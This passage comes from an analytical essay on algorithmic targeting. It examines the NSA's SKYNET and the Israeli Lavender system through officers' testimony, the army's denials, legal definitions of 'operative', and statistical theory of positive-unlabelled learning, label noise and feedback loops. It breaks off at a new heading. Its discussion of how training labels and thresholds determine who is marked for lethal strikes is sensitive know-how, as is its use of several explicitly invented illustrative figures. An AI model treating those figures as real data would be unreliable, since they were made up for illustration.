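In 2017 Zaidan sued over his suspected place on the US government's "kill list". In 2018 a US judge accepted for the sake of argument that SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist, but dismissed his claim as speculative because he had not alleged that the United States had targeted even one person on the SKYNET list.

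The death toll is also evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that SKYNET killed thousands of innocent people. The Director of National Intelligence's figures for 2009 to 2015 add up to roughly 2,400 to 2,700 deaths of every kind. That total may be too low, but for the claim to be true, SKYNET would have had to be behind most of the deaths in the campaign, including those before the engineers presented their preliminary results.

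The system may still have contributed to some strikes indirectly. An analyst might have had a phone tapped because of its score, and the intercepted calls might have gone into a file that led to a strike. The file could cite those calls without mentioning the model. An investigator would need to know which of the 500 top-scoring phones the agency went on to tap and what happened to their owners. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about how it used information on the people SKYNET identified.

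## A disputed case: Lavender and the meaning of "Hamas operative"

Lavender is an Israeli military system. Intelligence officers who used it say it scored most people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. They say it worked much as SKYNET did, by finding people who resembled those on a list of known militants, but that its results led directly to air strikes on homes. The army denies this and calls Lavender a database. Outsiders cannot check either account, because the officers spoke anonymously and the army has published none of the system's records. However, an Israeli officer described a system of this kind at a university conference in February 2023, eight months before the war and before the controversy over Lavender.

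### The 2023 lecture

The speaker, whom the press called Colonel Yoav, ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a system that "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of "previously incriminated people". Incrimination is the army's term for gathering evidence that someone belongs to an enemy group.

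The Jerusalem Post reported that the unit takes "original subgroups", works out their close circle of personal connections, calculates features, ranks the results and sets thresholds. Intelligence officers then give feedback, which the unit uses to improve the algorithm. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the presentation and identified the method as positive-unlabelled learning, which the NSA's engineers had used with their seven courier phones. The organisation believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

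The colonel said his unit had used the system in the Gaza war of May 2021, when new digital methods helped produce 200 new targets in ten days. At 20 a day, officers could have investigated every suggestion. The colonel stressed that people made the decisions.

Reports differ on whom the system was used to find. According to Ynetnews, it picked out the leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". This is safer than searching the general population, because a mistake would identify a militant of the wrong rank rather than a civilian. But Human Rights Watch quotes the colonel as describing a tool "for finding new terrorists", and his slides showed the machine rating other Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. The system probably both identified leaders among known militants and searched for new ones.

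### What the officers reported and what the army denies

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine and Local Call published the investigation and, according to Fortune (2024), shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied briefly at the time and at length on a page of its website (IDF, 2024), which it last updated on 19 October 2026.

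| | Reported by the six officers | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A machine-learning system that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | A "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence |
| What it starts from | Data about known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives | Sources that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised |
| What its output means | In the first weeks of the war, officers essentially treated it as an order | It is never the sole basis for identifying a target |
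| What people check | That the target is a man, in about 20 seconds | An analyst applies the legal definitions, an intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander decides whether to strike |
| How many people it marked | Up to 37,000 | No figure, and no list of people approved for attack |

The officers also explained why the army wanted such a system. In earlier wars it had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After 7 October, they said, the army made every operative of Hamas's military wing a target who could be bombed at home, whatever his rank. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army did not know who the junior operatives were, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

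If B. is right, the army had the fewest confirmed examples of the people it wanted the system to find. It knew most about commanders, whose phone use and habits may be very different from a foot soldier's. Engineers who needed more examples would have been tempted to use any long list of people who worked for Hamas. None of the officers gave this as the reason for the choice of training data, but it would help to explain it.

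### Who counted as an operative in the training set

One source who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team had fed in data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, whose job is to fight fires and rescue people from collapsed buildings.

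He said that even if one believes these workers deserve to be killed, training the system on their communications makes it more likely to select civilians when the army runs it on everyone else. A rescue worker probably calls dispatchers, hospitals and colleagues at odd hours, as do many people who have nothing to do with Hamas.

The ministry's employees raise the same problem as the town's police officer. Under Melzer's test, they are civilians unless they also fight. Under the American test, their status depends on which organisation counts as the armed group. If it is only the military wing, they are outside it. If it is the whole of Hamas, they work under its direction, which the Pentagon lists as a sign of membership.

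According to the army's page, intelligence officers must follow a procedure that limits the people they may mark as targets to those who take a direct part in hostilities and "members of an organized armed group (like Hamas's military wing)". A firefighter on the ministry's payroll meets neither condition. If the source is right, the engineers trained Lavender on a broader category than the one the officers had to apply.

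Abraham does not report how many ministry employees the team included in the training data. Ten among several thousand fighters would hardly change the scores, but if ministry employees made up half the data, the model would learn to detect government workers. Some of the employees may also have served in the military wing, in which case their labels were correct.

Human Rights Watch worries about a related problem in Israeli military law, which allows the army to ban a wide range of associations as hostile. In the West Bank, the army has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people for membership alone. Human Rights Watch warns that using these definitions to train Lavender would put more civilians at risk, but does not claim that anyone did so.

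Another of Abraham's sources asked how close to Hamas someone has to be to count as affiliated with it. He wondered about a man who draws no salary from Hamas but "helps them with all sorts of things", and about a man who used to belong and has left. Under the law, the second man regains his protection if he has returned to civilian life, but a system trained on old files may still give him a high score because his contacts, and perhaps his phone, are the same as before.

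### What the 90% measured

According to the officers, intelligence staff checked Lavender by hand about two weeks into the war. They took a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that it was 90% accurate "in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas". The army then authorised sweeping use of the system.

The 90% figure is a precision, so it describes only the people Lavender selected, not the militants it missed. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people selected would be mistakes. If the sample had 300 people, sampling error alone would mean the true precision could be anywhere from about 86% to 93%, and the number of mistakes anywhere from roughly 2,600 to 5,100.

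The definition makes a larger difference. Abraham first gives the 90% as a measure of affiliation with Hamas, but later writes that the other 10% were "not members of the Hamas military wing at all". The checkers would have counted a Hamas tax clerk as correctly identified if they were looking for affiliation, but as a mistake if they were looking for membership of the military wing.

Affiliation is not a legal test. If the checkers did measure affiliation, and the rate held for all 37,000 people marked, the number who were not lawful targets would depend on how many of the affiliated people had roles that the law protects. The shares in the first column are invented.

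| Share of marked people who were affiliated with Hamas but not lawful targets | Precision for lawful targets | People marked who were not lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 3,700 |
| 10% | 80% | 7,400 |
| 30% | 60% | 14,800 |

Each percentage point adds 370 people. A lawyer who follows Melzer would count the ministry's clerks, police officers and firefighters in the first column's share, along with the military wing's cooks. An American lawyer would leave out the cooks, and might leave out some of the police.

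Some of the 10% without any affiliation may have fought on 7 October or afterwards. That would not usually make them lawful targets when they were attacked, because the officers said the army bombed people at home, usually at night. Even the American rule protects a civilian at such times if he has no pattern of fighting. Whether a man could lawfully be targeted at home therefore depends almost entirely on whether he was a member.

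There are conflicting hints about which definition the checkers used. The officers listed police and civil defence workers among the people whom Lavender "mistakenly" flagged, along with militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. This suggests a narrow definition that excludes police and civil defence workers. Yet the source from the data science team said that his colleagues had put such workers into the training set as examples of operatives. Both accounts could be true if the checkers and the engineers used different definitions. The army could settle the question by publishing the instructions it gave the checkers.

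Many of the mistakes were wrong under any definition of "operative". B. said most of them happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". War makes such mistakes more common. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, describes how to build a "target machine" and lists changing phones every few months and moving house frequently among the features that could raise a person's rating. Sariel does not mention Lavender, but if it used features like these, it would have become less reliable during the war, when bombing forced almost everyone in Gaza to move and people often changed, lent or lost their phones.

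### Two ways to move the bar

B. said the system marked 37,000 people "at its peak", but that the total kept changing depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He seems to have meant two things by "the bar".

B. said that on days when the officers ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. Lowering the threshold in this way adds people without changing the model or anyone's score. If the army reached 37,000 by lowering it after the hand check, the people it added resembled known operatives less than those in the sample did, and the precision for the whole group was probably below 90%. The figure of 3,700 would then be too low even as a count of errors about affiliation.

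The definition of a Hamas operative also changed. B. said that at times the army defined the term more broadly, "and then the machine started bringing us" police officers and civil defence personnel. He said they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers, and he thought it a shame to waste bombs on them. Broadening the definition in a learned system probably means adding a new kind of person to the training examples and training again, which changes everyone's score. A police officer's score could rise from 40 to 85 in a week even if the officer had done nothing differently.

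The testimony does not establish how often the army lowered the threshold or widened the definition. Unit 8200 could probably have retrained the system at short notice, since Colonel Yoav said his people had updated their systems 150 times during the ten days of fighting in 2021. Anyone who saw only the daily total could not tell which change the army had made.

The total of 37,000 is weak evidence that the definition was loose, because the army's database of named militants held over 47,000 people in 2025. That comparison depends on the database being accurate, and nobody outside the army knows whether Lavender's results had helped to fill it. Later writers have also been careless with the number. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, refers to "at least 37,000" recommendations in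 the first six weeks, although B. gave 37,000 as the peak.

Andersin's main argument, which does not depend on the number, is that an army undermines the rule that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians when it widens its category of operative to include police and rescue workers. She is right if officers acted on the wider category. The army maintains that they could not have, because analysts had to apply the legal definition to each person.

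### Whether an analyst's check can repair the label

The army's defence would be good if everybody followed the procedure described on its page. An analyst would examine the sources behind each suggestion, look for others, and mark the person as a target only if he belonged to the military wing or was fighting. Including firefighters in the training set would then take up some of the analysts' time, but no firefighters would end up on a target list.

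People may not have followed this rule, though. According to the officers, the only check before a strike on a junior militant, apart from an estimate of how many civilians it would kill, was to confirm that the target was a man, because the army assumed that the military wings had no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

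Such a check catches very few mistakes. It will stop an attack on a woman who is using her husband's old phone, but not on her brother if he is using it, and it will pass a male firefighter every time. It could have given the army a rough estimate of its errors without any extra checks. If wrong matches involve women about as often as men, the number of women officers rejected would be close to the number of men they wrongly approved. Abraham does not report how many women they rejected.

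Even a careful analyst could rely on a misleading label from earlier records. The army's page describes Lavender as connecting data about "operatives in terror organizations", but does not define "operative". The army adds that its analysts had previously "categorized" the underlying sources, but does not name the categories. Suppose one analyst had labelled a ministry employee as Hamas in 2019, meaning only that Hamas paid his salary. A second analyst reading that entry in 2023 may think it means he belonged to the military wing, and count it as independent support for the system's suggestion, even though the suggestion was based on the same entry.

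Some of the army's earlier statements are hard to reconcile with the lecture. In April 2024, in a reply quoted in The Independent's *Israel reportedly used ‘Lavender’ AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets*, the army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict "whether a person is a terrorist". Fourteen months earlier, in the lecture, one of its colonels had described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. The army may have stopped using that tool, or it may reserve the word "identify" for an analyst's formal decision. On the updated page, the army denies that Lavender selects targets "autonomously" or is the sole basis for selecting them, but does not repeat the denial about prediction.

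In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia argues that the distinction matters less than the army suggests. Even a tool that only finds correlations is a decision-support system, and analysts need to know how it groups people and how reliable the groupings are. He adds that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

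### How far the testimony can be trusted

The six officers had direct experience, and not all of them were hostile to Lavender. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source defended accepting its errors, saying there was no time to investigate every junior militant. Because these two sources defended the system, they had little reason to invent faults in it.

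The officers disagree about dates. The army reportedly authorised the widespread use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said the army added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems a few weeks in, when ground troops entered Gaza. Each man may have been describing his own unit, but the difference matters because, if E. is right, the army may never have attacked most of the 37,000 people Lavender marked.

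Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the two accounts can be reconciled because the army accurately describes what the tools were for and how the procedure was supposed to work, while the officers describe what people did with them in the first weeks. This is plausible for the dispute about checks. To support his explanation, he calculates that the air force hit about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of the war, too many for a small team of lawyers to review. This calculation is less useful for Lavender because those hours came before the reported authorisation and the total includes buildings.

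Elliott also pictures Lavender as a machine that finds people who match a list of attributes written by an officer. His example of a bad list is being male, of fighting age, and connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. If Lavender worked this way, a reviewer could read the definition and object to it. In the method Colonel Yoav described, nobody has to write a definition. It exists only in the choice of examples, so a reviewer would have to find out who each person on the training list was.

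In a reply to Elliott's essay, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected to basing any legal conclusions on unnamed sources. He is right that no one can check what an anonymous witness could have known. But it is hard to see how serving officers could have described a classified system under their own names, and the army has not offered a named witness who worked on the training data either.

Legal scholars have written much about Lavender since 2024, but mostly from the same testimony. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on it in June 2026 and discussed it with Kurz (2026) in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. Woodcock describes the score as the probability of membership in "or closeness to" militant groups, which would be an even looser category than affiliation. Rehak relies on journalists' investigations for the system's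 inputs, so their description is not independent confirmation.

Soldiers have given newer testimony in the documentary *NAZA*, which won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, directors Abraham and Szor (2026) present the film as the testimony of the people responsible for killing civilians in Gaza. *'NAZA' Trailer Reveals Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor's Hot-Button Doc* (Knapp, 2026) reports that 24 soldiers took part. Testimony from that many soldiers makes it harder to dismiss the original officers as a few malcontents, although Abraham worked on both the film and the earlier reporting.

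Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, uses the scale of the bombing to attack the army's defence. He argues that when officers approve targets by the thousand, the fact that a person signs off on each strike "tells us remarkably little about who is being killed". His essay treats much of the disputed testimony as settled, but this argument holds even if the army's account is correct, because a signature does not show which definition of "Hamas operative" the officer had in mind.

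Soldiers who approved or carried out strikes can describe how little they checked, but they may not know how the engineers labelled the training data. In the 2024 investigation, the claim about the ministry's employees comes from one man, whose name and exact job nobody has published.

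## What a model learns from disputed labels

If the engineers who trained Lavender did include rescue workers among their examples of operatives, statisticians can work out fairly exactly how that would change its scores. The same statistical theory applies to the NSA's courier model, because both systems learned from a list of known members and a large population whose membership was unknown.

### From labelled members to probabilities

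In the basic result, x stands for what the system records about a person, such as calls and travel. The value of y is 1 if the person really is a member of the group and 0 if not, and s is 1 if someone has labelled the person a member and 0 if nobody has.

The user wants to know P(y=1|x), the probability that a person with features x is a member. But the training data contains only x and s, so a model can only learn P(s=1|x), the probability that such a person is on the list.

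Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to get from one to the other. They assumed that only true members have labels and that the labelled members are a random draw from all members. The share of members who have labels, c, is then the same for every kind of member, so

P(s=1|x) = c × P(y=1|x)

and therefore

P(y=1|x) = P(s=1|x) ÷ c

Suppose an area has 2,000 fighters and the agency has identified 100 of them, so c is 5%. A man with a score of only 0.03 then has a 60% probability of being a fighter (0.03 ÷ 0.05). Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so an analyst who only wants to know whom to look at first can skip the division.

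Engineers can estimate c by averaging the model's scores for labelled members they left out of training. When Elkan and Noto tried this on artificial data, they got an estimate of 0.193 from 20 labelled examples, and the true share was 0.2. But if the labelled people come from a separate source, engineers cannot tell from the data how many members the population contains. The NSA's seven courier phones came from a separate source, so its engineers could not work out the number of couriers from their data.

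### Labels for people somebody had noticed

Agencies tend to find the members of armed groups who use phones, live near an informer or travel on watched roads, so the members they label are not a random sample. The constant c then becomes e(x), the probability that the agency has labelled a member who has the features x. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls this the propensity score. In a medical example from the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a sick person's chance of seeing a doctor, and so of being diagnosed, depends on social position and on how severe the symptoms are.

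The model learns e(x) × P(y=1|x), where e(x) is the share of fighters with features x whom the agency has identified and P(y=1|x) is the chance that a person with those features is a fighter. This product can rank people in the wrong order. Suppose the agency has identified 20% of the fighters who phone their commanders often, but only 1% of those who rarely use a phone. A frequent caller with a 10% chance of being a fighter scores 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.02. A man who rarely calls and has a 50% chance scores 0.01 × 0.50, or 0.005. The frequent caller scores four times as high, although he is one-fifth as likely to be a fighter, because the score measures how much someone resembles the people the agency has already identified.

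An engineer cannot divide out e(x) without knowing it, and the training data reveals only its product with the probability of membership. A score of 0.02 could come from a 10% chance of membership and a 20% chance that a member is labeled, or from 40% and 5%. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods either estimate e(x), the propensity score, or make overly restrictive assumptions about how people got their labels. It proposes a less restrictive assumption, but outsiders cannot judge whether any such assumption is reasonable for a secret target list.

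A test can sometimes show that the labels are not random. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) develops one, based on the fact that a random draw of members must have the same mix of features as the whole membership. The Phoenix files from Vietnam fail by a wide margin. Low-ranking volunteers made up about half of the people neutralised but less than a quarter of the suspects still at large, so the two groups cannot both be random draws from the same movement.

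### Non-fighters among the examples

Elkan and Noto also assumed that nobody who is not a member has a label. That assumption fails if the list of "operatives" contains people who do not fight and the user is looking for fighters. Let ε be the fraction of non-fighters on the list. Let f(x) be how common the features x are among the listed fighters, and g(x) how common they are among the listed non-fighters. The examples from which the model learns then have the distribution

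(1 − ε) f(x) + ε g(x)

A well-trained model ranks people by how much more common their features are on the list than in the population. The invented figures below compare two patterns of phone use when 30% of the people on the list are rescue workers.

| | Night calls to hospitals and dispatchers | Calls to known commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters with the pattern, f(x) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share of rescue workers with the pattern, g(x) | 5% | 0.1% |
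| Share of the whole population | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Times more common on a list of fighters only | 0.5 | 10 |
| Times more common on the mixed list | 7.9 | 7.2 |

When a model is trained on the clean list, calling hospitals at night makes a person look slightly less like a fighter than average. When it is trained on the mixed list, the same habit is a stronger sign of being a fighter than calling a commander. The model has correctly learned what the people on the mixed list have in common, so this is not a defect.

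The effect depends heavily on ε. If rescue workers made up 5% of the list, the night-call pattern would be 1.7 times as common there as in the population, still far below the other pattern at 9.5. So it matters a great deal how many ministry employees Lavender's engineers included, and that number is missing. The night-call pattern would also fit nurses, taxi drivers and people with a sick parent, none of whom need work for the ministry.

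### One model with two precisions

An invented example shows how the dispute over definitions affects a system's measured performance. In an area of 100,000 people, 2,000 fight for an armed group and 3,000 work for it without fighting, as clerks, police officers or firefighters. A model trained on a list that includes both groups flags some people from each.

| | People | Share flagged | Number flagged |
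|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Employees who do not fight | 3,000 | 30% | 900 |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 0.2% | 190 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,290 |

If employees count as members, the precision is (1,200 + 900) ÷ 2,290, or 92%. If only fighters count, it is 1,200 ÷ 2,290, or 52%. An officer who hears "92%" and assumes that it refers to fighters will expect about 190 mistakes among the people flagged, when 1,090 of them are not fighters.

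Checking more cases would make each figure more exact but would not close the gap between them, because the checkers were asking a different question for each. With 300 flagged people, about the size of the hand check that officers described for Lavender, sampling error is roughly three percentage points either way for the first figure and six for the second. If investigators checked all 2,290, there would be no sampling error, and the figures would still be 92% and 52%.

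The share of members the model finds moves in the opposite direction, from 60% of the fighters to 42% of the 5,000 people on the payroll. Someone who took the precision from the broad definition and this share from the narrow one would report 92% and 60%. Both figures are calculated correctly, but no single definition of membership gives both.

### Which errors a statistician can correct

Researchers call wrong entries in training data "label noise". The easiest kind to handle is random error at a fixed rate. Let ρ₀ be the share of non-members whom the records list as members, and ρ₁ the share of members whom the records list as non-members. Then

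P(s=1|x) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × P(y=1|x)

If clerks wrongly enter 10% of non-members and leave out 20% of members, a score of 0.45 corresponds to a 50% probability of membership, or (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70. Elkan and Noto's formula covers the case in which no non-members are wrongly entered (ρ₀ = 0). Random mistakes of this kind make the training data less informative, but they don't change the order in which an ideal model ranks people, and an engineer who knows both error rates can correct the scores.

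The error rates must usually come from outside the data. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows why. If a small fraction of non-members is mixed in with the true members and the mixture is treated as the "true" class, it fits the observed records exactly as well as the truth does, once the error rates are suitably adjusted. Without further assumptions about what members look like, nobody can calculate ε from the training set alone, and somebody has to investigate a sample of the people on the list.

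Labeling mistakes are harder to correct when their likelihood depends on the person being labeled and not only on the class. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupted the same data ten times with each kind of error. Errors that depended only on the class were spread evenly across its members, while errors that depended on the individual case affected the same cases repeatedly. A second clerk following the same instructions would therefore tend to repeat the first clerk's mistakes, and averaging their labels would not remove them.

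Methods for this harder kind of noise still need the label to carry some information about every sort of person. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that the rate at which civilians are labeled as combatants (ρ₀) and the rate at which combatants are labeled as civilians (ρ₁) always add up to less than 1, though both may vary with x. The counting rule that American officials described in 2012 breaks this condition. If analysts enter every unidentified man of fighting age near a target as an enemy, they mislabel all the civilians among them (ρ₀ = 1) and miss none of the fighters (ρ₁ = 0). The two rates then add up to 1, and the formula multiplies P(y=1|x) by zero. Every such man gets the same label whether or not he was a fighter, so no later correction can recover the difference.

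*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes another well-known model, named after the statistician Tsybakov, which allows the label error rate to approach one half, as in a coin toss, as long as the highly uncertain cases are not too numerous. Armed groups do not fit this condition well. In the example above, the people near the line between member and civilian outnumber the fighters by three to two.

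Disagreement about the definition is not noise in any of these senses, because the theory assumes that each example has one true label that the engineer cannot see, which *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) calls a "latent, clean label". A cook in an armed group has one label under the Red Cross test and another under the American test, so a list that includes him has no defined error rate until someone chooses between them. The labels may then be easy to correct. A clerk can relabel the cooks quickly if the records include each person's job, but if they only contain the word "operative", the engineer still has to guess ε.

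### When only some people get an outcome

Instead of taking labels from a list, armies and agencies can train a system on what they found out after acting, for example whether a detained man turned out to belong to the group. But they learn this only about the people they acted against. Statisticians call this the problem of "selective labels", and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the trial or committed another crime. In a war, the missing information is about the people left alone, because interrogators can question only those whom troops detained.

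Engineers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it under-represents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this often fails for selective labels, even when the engineer can see everything the decision-makers saw. If soldiers never detained a certain kind of person, the records contain nobody of that kind to give more weight to. The problem is harder when the decision-makers also had information that the system lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the records may then establish only a range for a system's performance, and that a single figure requires assumptions about why people were chosen.

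*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) disputes the general rule that biased decisions produce a biased model, but names two conditions under which they do: engineers train the model to predict the human decision itself, and they count everyone the humans did not select as a negative. Lavender, as its critics describe it, would meet the first condition, since it learned from people whom analysts had already classed as operatives. SKYNET met both, since its engineers also treated 100,000 unselected phones as non-targets.

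The best recent evidence of how badly this can go comes from hospitals. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to find patients whose heart muscle is short of blood. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only with a test in which they pass a tube into the heart's arteries, and they order it for few patients. In the data, which came from an emergency department, doctors did this test within ten days of 2,437 visits and did neither it nor a stress test for 65,854 others.

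The researchers trained three models on the tested patients, using a stent or bypass operation as the sign of disease. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the problem above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on tested patients. For untested patients, the researchers had to use serious heart events in the next 30 days instead. On these patients the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, so they tended to rank patients who had these events below patients who didn't.

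Schubert and colleagues think the cause is how doctors decide whom to test. A patient whose ECG looks normal usually gets the test only if something else, such as the symptoms or a blood result, is alarming. Many of these patients turn out to be ill. A model that sees only the ECGs of tested patients therefore learns that a normal-looking ECG is a warning sign, and then applies that lesson to thousands of healthy people with normal ECGs.

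In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on ECGs from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had the invasive test, using a different diagnosis as the label each time. They then applied the models to the first hospital's patients.

| Diagnosis used as the label | AUC, tested patients | AUC, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery, often visible on an ECG | 0.636 | 0.709 |
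| Unstable angina, often invisible on an ECG | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Broad label covering several kinds of heart attack and unstable angina | 0.687 | 0.517 |

The broad label looks best when researchers can examine only the tested patients, but it is almost useless on everyone else. About 70% of its positive cases in training were unstable angina. The broad label is medically respectable, as "member of the organisation" may be legally respectable, but it mixes cases the model can detect with cases it cannot.

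A similar failure could occur in targeting if soldiers detained men with unremarkable phone habits only when an informer had named them, and those men often proved to be members. A system that saw the phone records but not the informers' tips would learn that unremarkable habits are suspicious. In the researchers' simulations, weighting cases by the ECG alone did not prevent this kind of reversal, but weighting them by the true reasons for testing, including those hidden from the model, did. To make the same correction, an army would need to have recorded why it detained each person.

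One weakness of the medical result is that it used later heart events as a stand-in for missed diagnoses in untested patients. Heart events can have other causes, and a missed diagnosis does not always lead to one. This probably explains some of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because the blocked-artery model predicted the same events well. The theory also has trouble with one type of heart attack, which the researchers had expected to be harder to see on an ECG and for which the model scored 0.680 on untested patients. More important for a comparison with war, the hospital had records of what happened over the next month to tens of thousands of people it had not tested. An army has no such records for the people it left alone, so its model could rank people backwards without the army ever finding out.

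### When flagged people become new examples

A system's mistakes can also end up in its training data. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, warn that biased outputs become data for later decisions if reviewers don't catch them. Their argument is conceptual, without measurements, and the closest evidence comes from policing.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled a city with one patrol and two areas. Each day the patrol goes to an area with a probability equal to that area's share of past crime records. If it finds a crime, it adds a record, which makes a return visit more likely. They proved that if the patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, it eventually spends all its time in the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run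 split depends on luck and on how many records each area had at the start, so the system never learns that the areas are the same.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, if both areas began with 100 records, the patrol would have to log over three trillion crimes before the 11% area accounted for nine-tenths of them. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would take about 9,000. The loop is dangerous when the gap is wide, and in targeting it may be very wide. The agency in the earlier example was twenty times as likely to notice one kind of fighter as another.

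Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with drug-crime figures from Oakland, California. A fair division would have sent 57% of patrols to the busiest area and 43% to the next, but the simulation drifted towards sending all of them to the first. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the police go, reduced the drift but did not remove it. Discarding records in proportion to the patrol time that produced them did work. If the patrol spends 90% of its time in an area, the system should ignore 90% of the crimes it finds there. An army could use this method only if each file showed whether the system's own score had led anyone to look at the person.

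The evidence from policing is mixed. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore from 207,447 crime records. Ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where crime has been dense, also produced feedback. The newer predictive method was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, and in some settings the bias sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods rather than Black ones. The study also summarises a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when analysts did. The trial found no significant racial difference in arrests, but it did not examine the effects of using the algorithm for years. Feedback seems to magnify whatever imbalance the records contain, so one has to examine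 the records to know the direction of the bias.

All these studies concern places, but Chicago's police scored people, which is closer to targeting. In March 2013 they drew up a list of 426 people, using a model that estimated who was likely to be *killed* from how often someone had been arrested alongside people who later became homicide victims. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who had arrest records but were not on it, weighted to match on past arrests, age and other factors. Over the next year, the listed people were no more or less likely to be shot, but they were an estimated 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

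The police explained that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects. They were therefore using a list of likely victims, with the same names on it, as a list of likely offenders. The estimate depends on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the comparison group, so its size is very uncertain. The researchers also point out that the list may have helped the police catch people who had fired the shots.

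Later versions of the model used a person's own arrests as inputs, including arrests for weapons offences and violence. An arrest that the list had prompted could therefore raise the same person's score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) criticised the police for counting arrests that had not led to a conviction, which in effect treated everyone arrested as guilty. People who had been shot but never arrested got no score. Nobody has shown that arrests prompted by the list raised scores and led to further arrests, and the police's failure to update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019 may have prevented this.

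The Inspector General also found that people using the score had come to read it as a sign of gang membership. Of 398,684 people with a score, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. One district commander guessed about 95% were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were. If officers like these later supplied labels for a new gang database, the old scores would become evidence of membership.

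The loop may be worse in war than in policing. Residents phone the police about crimes, so some police records do not depend on patrols, while an intelligence agency collects most of its own data. A court may acquit someone the police arrested by mistake, and an engineer can use the acquittal to correct the label, but a man killed in a strike has no trial, and the strike report may record him as an enemy by default. However, soldiers who detain someone can learn much more about him than a patrol learns from a crime report.

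To continue the invented example from earlier, suppose the engineers trained the model on 1,000 people, of whom 300 were non-fighters, so ε was 30%. The model flags 2,290 people, 1,090 of whom do not fight, and the army records all of them as operatives. In the next round of training, ε is (300 + 1,090) ÷ 3,290, or 42%, and the scores of rescue workers and clerks rise again. If analysts instead investigated every flagged person under the narrow definition and removed nine in ten of the non-fighters before adding the remaining people to the list, ε would fall to about 18%.

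## How the definition enters language models and image recognition

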